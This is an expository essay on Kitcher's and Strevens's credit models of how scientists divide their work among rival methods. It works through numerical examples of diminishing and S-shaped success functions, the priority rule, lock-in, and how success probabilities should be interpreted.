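# Known success probabilities and diminishing returns in credit models of how scientists divide their work

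## The credit model and what it assumes

Philosophers of science use the term "division of cognitive labor" for the way a scientific community spreads its members over rival approaches. Scientists mostly choose their own projects, taking into account what their colleagues are doing and the grants, prizes and prestige they might win. Weisberg observes in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) that this unplanned coordination seems to help science succeed. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens built mathematical models to explain how it could. In their models, scientists compete for credit, and this competition leads them to spread out over different approaches.

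### The very important molecule

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, begins with a fable about chemistry in the 1780s, when phlogiston theory (an older account of burning) was losing ground to Lavoisier's. Suppose that a single experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favor of phlogiston to 51–49 against it. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories almost at once. A ruler who wanted her chemists to reach the truth eventually would instead want some of them to stay with phlogiston theory, because the evidence is so evenly balanced.

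The algebra is easier for methods than for theories, so Kitcher turns to a second example. Many chemists want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". Method I uses X-ray crystallography photographs to rule out bonding patterns. Method II is guesswork with toy models. Everyone agrees that a lone chemist has better odds with method I, and since every chemist is rational, they all use it. But only method II could have revealed this molecule's structure, so they have not found it.

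Kitcher gives each method a success function p(n), the chance that the method delivers the answer when n people use it. (The name is Strevens's; Kitcher calls it a return function.) The function is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off toward a ceiling, which is the chance of success the method would have with unlimited workers. Methods can also differ in responsiveness, which is how quickly the chance approaches the ceiling as people join. Kitcher admits one exception to the rule that adding people never lowers the chance of success, which the philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to him. If the method is to watch sensitive animals in the field, a crowd of observers will disturb them.

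With N chemists in all, n of them on method I, the community wants to make

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − (chance that both methods deliver)

as large as possible. The division that does so is the community optimum. Kitcher sets the last term to zero, which amounts to assuming that at most one of the two methods can work. He says that this only shortens the algebra and that similar conclusions follow without it.

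Some invented figures for five chemists make the rest easier to follow. All are percentages.

| Chemists on the method | Method I: chance of success | Added by the last to join | Chance per chemist | Method II: chance of success | Added by the last to join | Chance per chemist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 45 | 15 | 22.5 | 21 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 17.7 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
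| 4 | 58 | 5 | 14.5 | 26 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 | 12 | 27 | 1 | 5.4 |

A method's marginal return is the amount the last chemist to join adds to its chance of success. Its average return is its chance of success divided by the number of chemists working on it. Both methods have diminishing returns, so each additional chemist adds less than the one before.

If all five chemists use method I, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. Putting four on method I and one on method II raises the chance to 58 + 15 = 73%. Putting three on method I and two on method II raises it to 53 + 21 = 74%. This is the best split for the community, because a second chemist on method II adds 6 points, while a fourth on method I would add only 5.

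High-minded chemists will not divide themselves between the methods in the way that is best for the community. Kitcher reads "choose the method most likely to yield the answer" in two ways. A chemist might ignore everyone else and compare p₁(1) with p₂(1), here 30 with 15. Or she might look at which methods her colleagues are using and join the group that would have the better chance with her in it. If her four colleagues are all on method I, she compares 60 with 15. Either way, she picks method I, and so does everyone else. Defining a rational scientist as one who chooses whatever is best for the community would remove the problem, but Kitcher thinks it better to admit that this is an altruistic ideal, different from the rationality that philosophers have traditionally discussed.

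### Three ways to hand out credit

Kitcher then imagines a neighboring country where the chemists are ruthless egoists who want the prize that will go to whoever finds the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's expected credit is p(n)/n, the average return. Expected credit would be the same if everyone using the winning method shared the prize equally. Kitcher compares this to a lottery that may or may not pay out, where each ticket is worth less as more people hold tickets.

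A chemist on method I gains by moving to method II if

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

where the added 1 is the chemist who moves. When nobody on either side can gain by moving, the community is at a credit equilibrium. In the example that happens at four and one. The lone chemist on method II expects 15 and would get 12 by rejoining the crowd; each of the four expects 14.5 and would get 10.5 by leaving it. So the egoists have a 73% chance of finding the structure, against 60% for their high-minded neighbors.

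They also miss the optimum by a point, because under equal shares a newcomer gets part of the credit for successes her colleagues would have had without her. The fourth chemist on method I adds 5 points to its chance of success but expects 14.5 in credit. Wherever returns diminish, average returns exceed marginal ones, so people can benefit from joining a project even when they add little to it.

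Kitcher also requires that the community be able to reach the equilibrium from any starting point, one self-interested move at a time. This community meets the requirement. If all five scientists start on method I, one gains by leaving (15 against 12), and after that no one gains by moving.

Strevens proposed a rule that prevents free riding. Under this scheme, which he calls Marge, scientists earn credit in proportion to what they add to their project's chance of success, as Muldoon and Weisberg restate it in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). A scientist's expected credit is the marginal return, p(n) − p(n − 1), times the size of the reward. With four chemists on method I and one on method II, a chemist on method I earns 5 but could earn 6 by switching, so one of them switches. At three and two, nobody wants to switch, and this division is optimal. The result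 does not depend on these particular figures. When only one method can work, a chemist's credit under Marge equals her contribution to the community's chance of success, so any move that raises her credit also raises that chance. With diminishing returns, the division at which no such move remains is the best one.

Real science assigns credit by the priority rule, not by marginal contribution, so the first to make a discovery gets all the credit. Strevens's definition of the rule, quoted in Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021), has two parts. Rewards depend on actual achievement alone, with nothing for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement. Kitcher's prize also goes to a single winner, but he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. A chemist using method II can lose a race to method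 I only if that assumption is dropped.

That changes the optimum as well as the incentives. Suppose that the two methods succeed or fail independently and that a second discovery of the same structure is worth nothing. A three-two split now gives the community a 62.9% chance of at least one success, and a four-one split gives 64.3%. The best division has shifted toward the stronger method because any success on the weaker one is now more likely to be redundant. Rewards under Marge don't depend on the other project, so two chemists still choose method II. Under the priority rule, chemists who come second receive nothing. This is more likely to happen on the weaker project, so more of them prefer the stronger one. According to Muldoon and Weisberg, Strevens makes his case through this comparison. More scientists choose the project with the higher ceiling under the priority rule than under Marge,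 and that brings the community closer to its optimum.

However, the incentive to join the stronger project may not produce the best division of labor. If the two methods are equally fast, and everyone on the method that succeeds first has an equal chance at the prize, the lone chemist on method II expects about 10.7 but could expect 12 by joining the others. She switches, and the community's chance of success returns to 60%. This example has only five people, and the loss could be much smaller in a larger community. But a modeler still has to show that the rule brings the community "near the optimum" for particular success functions, because this does not follow from the rule's definition.

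### What Kitcher and Strevens claim

Kitcher claims only that "there are conditions under which the Hobbesians do better than their epistemically pure cousins", and that under some of those conditions the Hobbesians, who pursue the prize, come as close to the optimum as one likes. He reaches a parallel result for rival theories, with posterity's regard for a theory's early champions in place of the prize, though this requires heavier simplifications. He does not say that actual science meets the conditions. Muldoon and Weisberg read him as building a basic model without recommending any policy. On their reading, he would be surprised if the present incentives in science were anywhere near the best available.

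Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses the model to explain why science has the priority rule at all. He argues that reward schemes are devices for allocating researchers to programs so that society benefits as much as possible, and that the priority rule is "especially well suited" to cases where any success after the first brings little extra benefit. He takes such cases to be characteristic of science. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) says that on his earlier proposal the rule brings about "something close to a socially optimal distribution", and then examines how it can fall short. Muldoon and Weisberg put his view slightly more strongly, as the claim that the priority rule is the best incentive structure for allocating researchers. Both versions are claims about an existing institution, so unlike Kitcher's claim, they depend on how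 well the model fits real scientists.

### The assumptions

Muldoon and Weisberg pick out four assumptions behind both men's results.

- Scientists maximize their own reward and respond rationally to whatever incentives the community has set up.
- They choose among projects fixed in advance. Nobody invents a third method halfway through.
- Every scientist knows how many people work on each project before choosing one. This is the distribution assumption. Since no one could know such a thing about all of science, Muldoon and Weisberg take it to cover a single research domain.
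- Every scientist knows the true success function of every project. This is the success function assumption.

The two knowledge assumptions are needed because an egoist deciding whether to switch has to compare p₁(n)/n with p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1), which requires knowing the headcounts and the functions. At any one moment, she needs only each function's value close to the current headcount or, under Marge, how much it rises there with one more person. But the headcounts change as people move, and the community will settle where the model predicts only if people judge correctly at every step.

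A fifth assumption is diminishing returns. Strevens requires them, as Muldoon and Weisberg note. Kitcher treats them as one of two cases and doubts that they are realistic for small groups. His other case is an S-shaped function, which rises slowly at first, then quickly once a critical mass of people has joined, then slowly again near the ceiling. Under an S-shaped function, the first person to try a neglected method may add almost nothing, so the argument that one egoist would switch to method II does not always hold.

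The models also leave out differences in talent and interest, as Kitcher mentions. He holds the size of the workforce fixed, and both he and Strevens do the calculation for one representative scientist whose situation is the same as everyone else's. Later critics Rubin and Schneider point out that the priority rule has its good effect only if scientists believe that they will receive credit for their discoveries, not merely that they ought to. Rubin and Schneider cite the sociologist Robert Merton for evidence that scientists expect recognition to come more easily to some than to others. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the rule discourages anyone from checking whether findings replicate, although its defense also assumes that they do.

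Every model needs assumptions of this kind, called idealizations, which the modeler knows to be false but makes anyway to keep the model simple enough to understand. Kitcher explicitly discusses the need for scientists to know the success functions, although Muldoon and Weisberg write that neither he nor Strevens does. He asks whether it is "highly unrealistic" to suppose that his chemists have enough information about the probabilities, and replies that this is an idealization like the one philosophers make when they assign exact numbers to scientists' confidence in a theory. Working scientists have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded, or that it has little chance without a critical mass of people, and the model replaces that sense with a number.

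Whether that reply is good enough depends on how strongly the figure affects the result. Fuller (2025) traces the general worry to the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that with many models one cannot tell whether a result comes from the realistic assumptions or depends on an unrealistic one. Levins's remedy was robustness analysis, which means changing the assumptions one at a time and checking whether the result still holds. Muldoon and Weisberg say the modeler must show either that an idealization is approximately true or that it does not drive the main result. They argue that the distribution assumption and the success function assumption meet neither condition.

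## How the chance of success rises with effort, and why the shape matters

Kitcher requires a success function to rise from zero to a ceiling. Many curves do this, and how well competition for credit divides the chemists depends on the curve's shape. Competition usually divides them fairly well when returns diminish, but it may leave all of them on the same method when the function is S-shaped.

### Independent attempts

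The simplest source of diminishing returns is duplication. Suppose that each chemist makes one attempt to find the structure, that every attempt has the same chance q of working, and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes the next no more or less likely. All n attempts fail with chance (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each chemist has a 5% chance of finding the answer (q = 5%), the first adds 5 percentage points to the overall chance of success. The second adds only 4.75, because 5% of the time the first has already found it. The fiftieth adds only 0.4, because 92% of the time somebody else has already found it.

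If we set k = −ln(1 − q), then (1 − q)ⁿ becomes e^(−kn), and the chance of success becomes 1 − e^(−kn). Here k measures responsiveness. When q is small, k and q are almost equal (q = 0.05 gives k = 0.051).

This curve climbs toward 100%, which suits only a method that is sure to work eventually. Suppose instead that there is a chance p that the method can reveal the structure at all, and that the attempts are independent if it can. The success function is then

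p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

This is the first of Kitcher's two functions. The reading fits what he says about his probabilities, although he does not derive the function this way. He says the probabilities are relative to what the community currently knows about the molecule, and that chemists might base them on how often each method has worked on similar molecules. The ceiling then represents ignorance that all the chemists share, so adding crystallographers won't help if X-ray photographs cannot settle the structure.

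### Problems of unknown difficulty

Now suppose q is uncertain, and is equally likely to be 0.5% or 9.5%, depending on how hard the problem is. The average is still 5%, and the first chemist still adds 5 points. But the chance of success after 50 attempts is 61%, compared with 92% when q is certain to be 5%. Fifty attempts solve an easy problem 99% of the time, with most of them unnecessary, but solve a hard one only 22% of the time. Reaching a 92% chance overall would take about 370 attempts.

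Each failure is now also evidence that the problem is the hard kind. After 50 failures, the odds of that are more than 100 to 1, and the next attempt has a 0.6% chance of succeeding. So a chemist could know the average chance per attempt exactly and still overestimate a 50-person project's chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. She would make the same mistake if her colleagues shared a wrong idea about the molecule, because they would then tend to fail together.

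Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, derives the whole success curve from uncertainty about how difficult a problem is. He assumes each problem has a threshold D, where spending less than D achieves nothing and spending D solves the problem completely. Success is therefore a step function of the resources spent. Because nobody knows beforehand where the step is, the chance of success with z resources is the probability that D is at most z.

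The value of any success function at n can be read as the chance that the problem needs at most n people, and the marginal return of the nth person as the chance that it needs exactly n. Diminishing returns mean that the problem is more likely to need few people than many. An S-shaped function means that the most likely number is somewhere in the middle.

Cotton-Barratt is interested in one-off questions with no good class of similar cases to compare them to, such as how hard it is to build an economically efficient fusion reactor or to settle the Goldbach conjecture. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that nobody would put more than 30% on the difficulty lying between X and 10X, whatever X is. Belief then has to spread over more than three orders of magnitude. He approximates it as flat on a logarithmic scale, from the smallest plausible difficulty x to the largest plausible difficulty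 y, and gets

chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is one person-year and y is 10,000, every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and every doubling adds 7.5. This is what people mean by logarithmic returns. The marginal return is proportional to 1/z, so one more person-year adds about 1.1 points when the total is 10 and 0.11 when it is 100. If the first 100 person-years have already failed, the next has a 0.22% chance of success, because failure has ruled out the possibility that 100 would be enough.

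He also considers the Pareto distribution as a model for more extreme ignorance. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is then α/z for some constant α, so it also falls as 1/z. But this model implies that the problem is certain to be solvable, and he points out that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

In his companion essay, Cotton-Barratt supposes that a field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. Problems of difficulty around 100 are then about as numerous and as valuable in total as problems of difficulty around 10, but take ten times as much effort to solve. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort yields about the same benefit, so the field's actual returns, as well as its expected returns, are roughly logarithmic.

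The order in which researchers take the problems matters less than one might think. Cotton-Barratt tries the extreme case where they know nothing and work on every problem at once with equal effort. His example has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. In his spreadsheet, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter of what it was after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it falls by a factor of 1.4 rather than the 2 that logarithmic returns would give, mostly because few problems are left and each gets more attention. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. He doubts this distortion matters much in practice, since work in a field tends to open up new questions.

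None of this was entirely new. Cotton-Barratt credits Nicholas Rescher with a law of logarithmic returns in science in 1978, which Rescher inferred from the observation that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. And Suppes (1982), in *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research*, simply assumed the logarithm. He divided a fixed budget among industrial, atomic and agricultural research in Pakistan, with expected benefit

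α log x₁ + β log x₂ + γ log x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the sums spent and the weights α, β and γ add up to one. The best budget gives each sector a share equal to its weight. This let Suppes work backward: if the 1966–67 budget was optimal, the weights were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. He calls the logarithm "idealized but not wholly unrealistic" and grants that one could challenge it as too simple.

But anyone who starts from the logarithm has already assumed that labor should be divided. Its slope grows without limit as spending approaches zero, so the first rupee in any sector is always worth spending, and no optimal budget leaves a sector empty.

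Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, and uses this to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. If one doubling of resources typically gives a 10% chance of a solution, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems need less than that. His exceptions include hauling away a pile of trash, which has roughly constant returns, and teleportation, which physics may forbid and which nobody has a plan to achieve even if it doesn't.

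A comment under Kwa's post gives a clearer exception. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on developing and distributing a vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. The commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", to be dropped once one knows something about the problem's structure. Another objection is that the usual explanation for diminishing returns, that researchers pick the low-hanging fruit first, assumes that some lines of inquiry are far more promising than others. The Effective Altruism Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* grants that this often seems true, but says that to a large extent the model "assumes the conclusion".

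The part of the curve near zero matters most for the credit models, because what one maverick can achieve on a neglected method determines whether anyone leaves the popular one. The logarithmic approximation is also weakest there. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort before the uncertain part begins. The first 999 units then give no chance of success, and a community can know this even if it has no idea how hard the rest will be.

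### A hundred chemists with diminishing returns

Kitcher works out his exponential case only in algebra, so the numbers here are invented. There are 100 chemists, the chance of success has a ceiling of 60% for method I and 30% for method II, and k = 0.05 for both. As in his simplified version, at most one of the methods can work.

At the community optimum one more chemist would add equally much to either method, since otherwise it would pay to move somebody. The slopes of the two success functions must therefore be equal:

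p₁ke^(−kn) = p₂ke^(−k(N − n))

Solving for n gives Kitcher's formula,

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

which is half the workforce plus a correction for the difference in ceilings. Here the correction is seven people. The best division puts 57 chemists on method I and 43 on method II and succeeds 83% of the time. Method I has twice the ceiling and yet deserves only 14 more chemists. With everyone on method I, the chance is 60%.

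If the chemists compete for the prize and all 100 work on method I, each expects 0.6% of it, while the first to switch would expect 1.5%. Chemists therefore switch until the split is 72 to 28. This raises the community's chance of success from 60% to 81%, about nine-tenths of the gain a perfect planner could achieve. The remaining gap comes from sharing the prize equally. The 72nd chemist on method I raises its chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points but expects 0.8% of the prize.

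How well this works depends heavily on responsiveness. With the same ceilings and other values of k, the results are as follows.

| Responsiveness k | Everyone on method I | Best division (I/II) | Chance of success | Credit equilibrium (I/II) | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 37.9% | 85/15 | 38.5% | 100/0 | 37.9% |
| 0.02 | 51.9% | 67/33 | 58.8% | 91/9 | 55.2% |
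| 0.05 | 59.6% | 57/43 | 83.0% | 72/28 | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 52/48 | 90.0% | 67/33 | 90.0% |

At k = 0.2 there are more than enough chemists for both methods, and almost any sensible split succeeds 90% of the time. At k = 0.02 competition captures only about half of the possible gain. At k = 0.01 nobody leaves method I, even though returns diminish everywhere and the community would do slightly better with 15 chemists on the other method. So diminishing returns are not enough for credit to divide the chemists, because a lone chemist on the neglected method must also have a better chance of success than her share of the crowd's chance.

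Kitcher's own result is for large k. If both methods are close to their ceilings, average returns are roughly p₁/n and p₂/(N − n), which are equal when method I has a share p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of the workforce. That share is two-thirds here, as in the bottom row. Kitcher adds in a footnote that the weaker method's ceiling must not be too low. At k = 0.05 the approximation is off by five people, because 28 chemists bring method II to only three-quarters of its ceiling.

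The table can also be read as describing a single community given more and more time. If chemists keep making independent attempts, n chemists working for t years have a chance p(1 − e^(−knt)) of success, so k = 0.01 per year becomes 0.05 over five years and 0.2 over twenty. A community with a one-year deadline should put 85 people on method I, and one with twenty years should split almost evenly. Kitcher rules out this dependence on time by assuming that the ratio between the two methods' chances is the same over any period. That assumption is hard to reconcile with independent attempts, because the method with more people on it approaches its maximum chance of success sooner and the other then catches up.

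### Critical mass

A small change to the independent attempts produces an S-shaped function. Suppose that a method needs two separate pieces of work and that half of its chemists try for each. Ignoring the ceiling, its chance of success is then (1 − e^(−kn/2))². With k = 0.05, two chemists succeed 0.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% if the method needed only one piece. Ten chemists reach 4.9% and twenty reach 15.5%, so the second ten add more than twice as much as the first. Each piece has diminishing returns, but the whole is S-shaped because progress on one piece is worth little until the other is likely to succeed too.

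Kitcher doesn't derive his S-shaped function. He imitates the logistic equation that population biologists use for growth (Muldoon and Weisberg later used a logistic curve in their simulations) and writes

p(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N²  for n up to kN
p(n) = p  for n beyond kN

Substituting x = n/(kN) simplifies the first line to p(3x² − 2x³). The curve starts flat, is steepest at n = kN/2, and flattens again at n = kN, where the method reaches its ceiling. The meaning of k has changed. It is now the fraction of the whole community that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so a larger k means a less responsive method.

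With the same 100 chemists and ceilings of 60% and 30%, but with k = 0.3, each method needs 30 people. Any division with at least 30 on each method has a 90% chance of success. But if everyone starts on method I, each chemist expects 0.6% of the prize. Here is what the members of a group would expect if they moved to method II together.

| Chemists who leave together | Method II: chance of success | Expected share of the prize for each |
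| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.36% |
| 7 | 4.1% | 0.59% |
| 8 | 5.3% | 0.66% |
| 15 | 15% | 1.00% |
| 30 | 30% | 1.00% |

A single chemist who left method I would trade a 0.6% chance of credit for a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves, and the community's chance of success stays at 60% when it could be 90%. Economists call this lock-in. If eight chemists moved together, all eight would gain, more would follow one at a time, and the community would settle at a split of 67 and 33 with the full 90% chance. That split is stable, but the chemists can't reach it from method I through individual choices.

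The chemists can also get stuck on the wrong method. If all 100 start on method II, each expects 0.3% of the prize, while the first to try method I would expect 0.2%, so no one gains by switching alone. The community then succeeds only 30% of the time. At least two chemists would have to switch together to get it unstuck.

The trap comes partly from the curve and partly from the way credit is shared. Marge, Strevens's rule that credits people for what they add, gets this community out of it. The hundredth chemist on method I gets no credit, because the method reached its ceiling with the thirtieth. She would get a little for starting on method II, so she switches, and each chemist who follows her adds more than the last until method II is half staffed. But if each method needed 120 chemists to reach its ceiling, 100 chemists who started on method II would stay there even under Marge, because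 it only rewards single moves and no single move would raise the chance of success. That chance would be 28%, compared with 56% if they all worked on method I.

As a remedy, Kitcher imagines the community divided into "fiefdoms", laboratories where the graduate students follow when the director switches methods. A laboratory with more than kN members could bring method II to its ceiling by itself. In the example, a laboratory of eight is enough to make the switch worthwhile. He concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy", with senior scientists telling junior ones what to work on, can make a community more flexible.

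The remedy has limits that Kitcher does not discuss. Suppose that k = 0.8, so that each method needs 80 people to reach its ceiling. There are too few chemists for both, but dividing them is still best. The community succeeds 67% of the time with 69 on method I and 31 on method II, against 60% with everyone on method I. Kitcher notes that such cases arise for k between one-half and one. But if everyone starts on method I, a laboratory head who wants the prize has no reason to move to method II, however many students would follow. Each chemist already expects 0.6% of the prize, and members of a group on method II could expect at most 0.42% each.

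Kitcher also says that self-interest fails when kN is too large, so for a fixed k it fails when the community is too big. In the example, where k is 0.3, a lone chemist gains by leaving method I if the community has at most 14 members and loses if it has 15 or more. This result depends on his function's odd assumption that the number of people a method needs grows in proportion to the community. If method II needed 30 people whatever the community's size, growth would help, because each chemist's share on method I would keep shrinking. In a community of 614 or more, the first chemist to leave would gain. Whether large communities are more prone to lock-in therefore depends on whether critical mass grows with the field, and for many methods there is no obvious reason why it should.

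Where crowding lowers a project's chance of success, as in Stich's example of the animal observers, splitting the prize equally makes the problem worse. Suppose that four observers have a 40% chance of success and a fifth would lower it to 35%. The fifth still expects 7% of the prize, so she will join unless she can get more elsewhere, even though the project is more likely to succeed without her.

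### When joining the crowd pays

In the cases so far, credit leads people to spread out because each member of a larger group gets a smaller share. Economists call the opposite situation "increasing returns to adoption", where something becomes more attractive as more people take it up. For example, an operating system has more software when more people use it. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that scientists choose between schools of thought in this way.

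They start from the idea that competing for a prize requires some agreement on the problem and what would count as solving it. They call this agreement a standard. Kitcher's chemists all share the same standard. When a field has several standards, scientists who share one may compete for credit, but they have a common interest in recruiting others to it, because the number of people who care about a problem determines how much recognition its solution brings.

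This is enough to undo Kitcher's mechanism in a simple case, where the prize for a method's success is proportional to the number of people working on it. A chemist's expected credit is the prize times p(n)/n, so if the prize is vn for some constant v, her expected credit is v × p(n). Each chemist then prefers whichever method would have the higher chance of success with her on it. The high-minded chemists choose the same way, and the prize was supposed to produce a better division of labor than theirs. In the example with diminishing returns and k = 0.05, all 100 chemists would stay on method I.

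De Langhe and Greiff don't use success functions. In their simulation each scientist has a personal preference between 0 and 1 for each of several standards, and in every round contributes to the standard with the highest value of

preference + c × (the standard's share of recent output)

where c is the strength of increasing returns. With c = 0, people follow their own taste and 1,000 scientists spread about evenly over five standards. As c rises, whichever standard happened to start out ahead grows at the expense of the rest. Once c reaches 1, a standard that has everyone keeps everyone, because its advantage in size is at least as large as any difference in taste.

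They then let scientists die and be replaced by newcomers, who are more likely to start in the larger schools. For c below 1, a dominant school eventually loses its position and another rises. In one run at c = 0.75, the leading school peaked at a little over 40% of the scientists before it declined. For c of 1 or more, lock-in is still permanent. When they also let scientists grow attached to the standard they have worked in, lock-in at c = 1 still occurred, but it took about 390 to 520 rounds on average, up from 66.

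De Langhe and Greiff conclude that Kitcher's result is a special case that does not hold when there are several standards instead of one. Their simulation does show that scientists disperse only if joining a crowd leaves the person who joins worse off. But they support increasing returns in science mainly by analogy with industries such as software, and they do not estimate c for any field. They also deliberately leave the value of each standard open. This leaves no community optimum for comparison, so their model can show that everyone ends up in one school but not that this is a loss.

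In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue that society should generally keep several projects going on any problem worth pursuing, because nobody knows which will succeed. The exception is when increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification, in which case "it would be desirable to pursue only one project". They mostly exclude this case from their own analysis by choosing cost functions that rule it out.

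Even then, Dasgupta and Maskin find that competition makes rivals choose projects that are too similar. Two research units each pick a project, and the winner takes everything. Projects that have less in common are less likely to succeed or fail together, but they cost more. When one unit picks a project less like its rival's, society gains because the chance that at least one succeeds goes up. That unit pays the whole extra cost, but part of the benefit goes to the rival, who now more often succeeds alone. So each unit's choice differs less from its rival's than it should. This is the same kind of bias as in the exponential example, where credit divided the chemists but left too many on the popular method.

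A similar exception arises with Kitcher's S-shaped function. Once k reaches 1, so that a single method could absorb the entire community, the best division puts everyone on method I. At k = 0.3, the same hundred chemists on method I are trapped 30 points below what the best division would achieve. The way a community divides its work therefore doesn't show on its own whether the community is trapped.

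## What it means to know a project's chance of success

The chemists in these examples all know the correct ceilings and value of k, as the success function assumption requires. In a real laboratory, nobody gives chemists these numbers, and it isn't obvious what a "60% chance of success" describes. It could be how often such projects succeed, a property of the project itself, or what chemists believe about it. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that only the last makes sense, and that scientists' beliefs will seldom agree.

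### How often such projects succeed

Muldoon and Weisberg briefly dismiss the idea that a project's chance of success is a frequency. The projects are presumably new and scientists will work on each one only once, so there is no series of trials in which to count successes.

Although the very important molecule is new, X-ray crystallography has been used before, so chemists can estimate its chance of success from its record on other molecules. In a footnote, Kitcher supposes that chemists have already used both methods on a large class of molecules, with similar numbers of people on each, and that method I has succeeded much more often. An insurer likewise estimates a new driver's risk from the records of other drivers.

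But Kitcher concludes from this record only that p₁(n) > p₂(n), and the models need numerical values. Suppose that the record covers 20 comparable molecules, which is more past cases than many fields could offer, and that method II worked on 3 of them. Suppose also that all 20 attempts were so well staffed that the record reflects the method's ceiling. The best estimate of the ceiling is then 15%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%. In the example of the hundred chemists, with diminishing returns, k = 0.05 and a ceiling of 60% for method I, the number of prize-seeking chemists who leave method I ranges from none if method II's ceiling is 3% to 35 if it is 38%. The record therefore leaves open almost everything the model is supposed to predict.

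A project's record also depends on how many people worked on it, as well as on how good it is. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity. Physicists worked on it intensively for about a decade after 1915, then mostly left it alone until the 1950s, when both the number of researchers and their output recovered. Anyone who judged the theory in 1940 by its rate of progress would have marked it down because few people were working on it. Kitcher avoids this problem by supposing that the two methods had similar numbers of workers. But if every past project had about twenty people, the record shows only the chance of success with about twenty people, not with five or fifty.

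### Chances that belong to the project

Muldoon and Weisberg think that Kitcher and Strevens mostly mean a chance that belongs to the project itself. Strevens writes repeatedly of a project's "intrinsic potential". Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that this makes sense. They argue that a maximum chance of success of 25% can't mean that a quarter of communities would succeed if one could set up the same community again and again, because the project's assumptions are either good or faulty. Phlogiston chemists had a chance of zero because they could never have found the real principles of chemical reactions, while the scientists who took DNA to be the molecule of heredity were correct and so had a chance of one, whatever the skeptics thought at the time. They conclude that any value in between must be subjective, and that success functions are "the bets the scientific community is willing to take".

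The phlogiston half of this argument is sound, but the DNA half proves less than it seems to, because it concerns only the ceiling, which is the chance of success with unlimited effort. Suppose crystallography can reveal the molecule's structure, so that its ceiling is 100%. If the chemists make independent attempts and k is 0.05, a group of five will still succeed only 22% of the time, and a group of twenty 63%.

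Kitcher draws this distinction when he turns from methods to theories. He writes q for the probability that a theory is true, and p\*(n) for the probability that a true theory overcomes its current problems when n scientists work on it. The theory's chance of succeeding is the product, q × p\*(n). If a theory has a 51% chance of being true, and a true theory would have a 40% chance of overcoming its problems with the people available, the product is about 20%. Learning later whether the theory was true would change the 51% to 0% or 100%, but it wouldn't change the 40%. Kitcher's examples include Wegener's theory of continental drift. The continents do move, but in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proof that no force could move them, so a geologist who worked on drift then was right but far from sure to succeed.

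Muldoon and Weisberg could reply that this 40% also reflects ignorance. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the success function for somebody who knew a problem's difficulty would jump from zero to one at a single headcount. So the project itself has an intermediate chance of success only if the search involves luck, such as which chemist happens to try which arrangement of atoms first. The search probably does involve luck, but nobody can say how much of the uncertainty comes from that and how much from not knowing how hard the problem is.

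A better reason to give up the intrinsic reading is that it would make the models pointless. In Kitcher's simplified case, at most one method can work. If the chemists knew that the ceiling was one for method II and zero for method I, the best division would put everyone on method II. Communities hedge because they don't know which method works, so the probabilities in the model have to reflect that ignorance.

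Kitcher's footnote allows for this, since his chances are relative to the community's evidence. Such a chance can be 60% even if crystallography is hopeless for this molecule, and a chemist who has misread the evidence can be wrong about it. Muldoon and Weisberg leave this option out and offer only intrinsic or subjective chances. But Kitcher himself declines to say exactly how to interpret the probabilities. He adds that, as far as he knows, any of the popular interpretations would do, though the phlogiston example suggests that some would not.

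### What scientists believe

If success functions are degrees of belief, scientists need not all have the same ones. Muldoon and Weisberg consider two ways they could come to agree. Scientists might agree before they look at the evidence, but this becomes less likely as the community grows, and Muldoon and Weisberg see no mechanism that would coordinate them. Or there might be so much evidence that everyone's beliefs converge, but they doubt that this happens often. In a scientific revolution of the kind the historian Thomas Kuhn described, the concepts and methods are all new and there is little evidence to use. In ordinary research there are past successes and failures, but these give only "qualitative support", so two scientists can agree that Project 1 is more likely to succeed than Project 2 and still have quite different success functions.

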